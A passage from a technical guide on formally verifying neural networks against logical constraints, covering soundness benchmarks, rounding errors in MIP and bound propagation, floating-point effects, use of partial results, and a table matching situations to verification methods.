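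SoundnessBench can't detect every problem, because a tool that always returns "unknown" makes no mistakes on it. The SAT ReLU benchmark complements it by turning logical formulas with known answers into networks, giving 50 true properties and 50 false ones. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA classified all 100 correctly, although two of them had reported false proofs on SoundnessBench. A practitioner should run both benchmarks on a new verifier, and again after changing its settings.

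### Rounding errors

A MIP solver treats a value as a whole number if it is within a small tolerance of one, often 0.00001. In the ReLU encoding, the inequality z ≤ u·a should force the output z to 0 when a is 0. If u is 1,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, z can reach 0.01. If u is 2, z can reach only 0.00002, so tight bounds also make the answer more accurate. This error adds false counterexamples, which the practitioner can detect by running the network on them.

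The opposite error, a false proof, is more serious because there is no input to rerun. It occurs when rounding makes the solver discard a case that contains a real counterexample. Bound propagation can also produce false proofs, because it adds up thousands of rounded products and the computed lower bound can end up slightly above the true minimum. A verifier can prevent this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors.

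The network itself also rounds when it runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. A proof about exact real numbers may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

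Proving slightly more than the rule requires can protect against rounding error. For "dog requires animal" with a threshold of 0.5, the verifier could search for an input that gives a dog output of at least 0.499 and an animal output of at most 0.501. If it proves that no such input exists, rounding errors below 0.001 in the outputs cannot break the rule. Practitioners can estimate the error by running the network both on the target hardware and in 64-bit arithmetic, then comparing the outputs. This doesn't give a guaranteed limit, so the margin should be much larger than the differences observed.

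A second verifier is also worth running on important properties, provided it doesn't share code with the first. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use the library auto_LiRPA, so a bug in that library could cause both tools to produce the same false proof.

### When the check doesn't produce a proof

A MIP solver that finishes returns the input with the smallest margin, which shows how badly the network can break the rule. Most bound-propagation tools stop at the first counterexample they find, which may break the rule only slightly. If the size of the violation matters, running the MIP to the end is worthwhile.

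One counterexample also doesn't show how much of the region is affected. The affected part may be only a narrow strip, as with the earthquake model. For some networks, NNV can compute the complete set of inputs that break a property. This is particularly useful with a mined constraint, because an expert can examine the whole set to judge whether the network or the constraint is wrong.

If the verifier runs out of time, the usefulness of its partial results depends on how it split the problem. A verifier that splits the input region may already have proved the property on some of the pieces, and those proofs remain valid. The practitioner could let the network act alone on those pieces and use a decoder or a human check elsewhere. A search that splits on neurons also proves some cases, but they are harder to use this way because they are defined by conditions on hidden neurons.

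### From situation to method

A practitioner doesn't need to verify a network against a constraint if the network always runs with a decoder that enforces that constraint and always returns a feasible answer. If the software uses the network's raw output whenever the decoder times out, the practitioner still has to verify the network alone.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A decoder always enforces the constraint | No check of the constraint; test whether the constraint is true, and check the stability of the answers if it matters |
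| The software sometimes bypasses the decoder | Check the network without the decoder |
| First check of any neural network | Gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN |
| Small ReLU network, or few unstable neurons | MIP with bounds from α-CROWN |
| Large network, or thousands of regions | Bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU |
| Only a few inputs | Split the input region; a solver-based tool such as nnenum may be quicker |
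| Sines, sigmoids or transformer layers | Bound propagation with a tool that supports them |
| Rule that counts labels | MIP with a 0-or-1 variable for each label |
| Ensemble of decision trees | MIP or SMT solver |
| The size of the worst violation matters | MIP, run until it finds the exact minimum |
| An expert has to judge where the rule fails | A tool that computes the full set of counterexamples, on a small network |
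| A wrong proof would be costly | Extra margin in the property, and a second verifier with separate code |
| The check times out | Tighter bounds, a smaller region, or a decoder |
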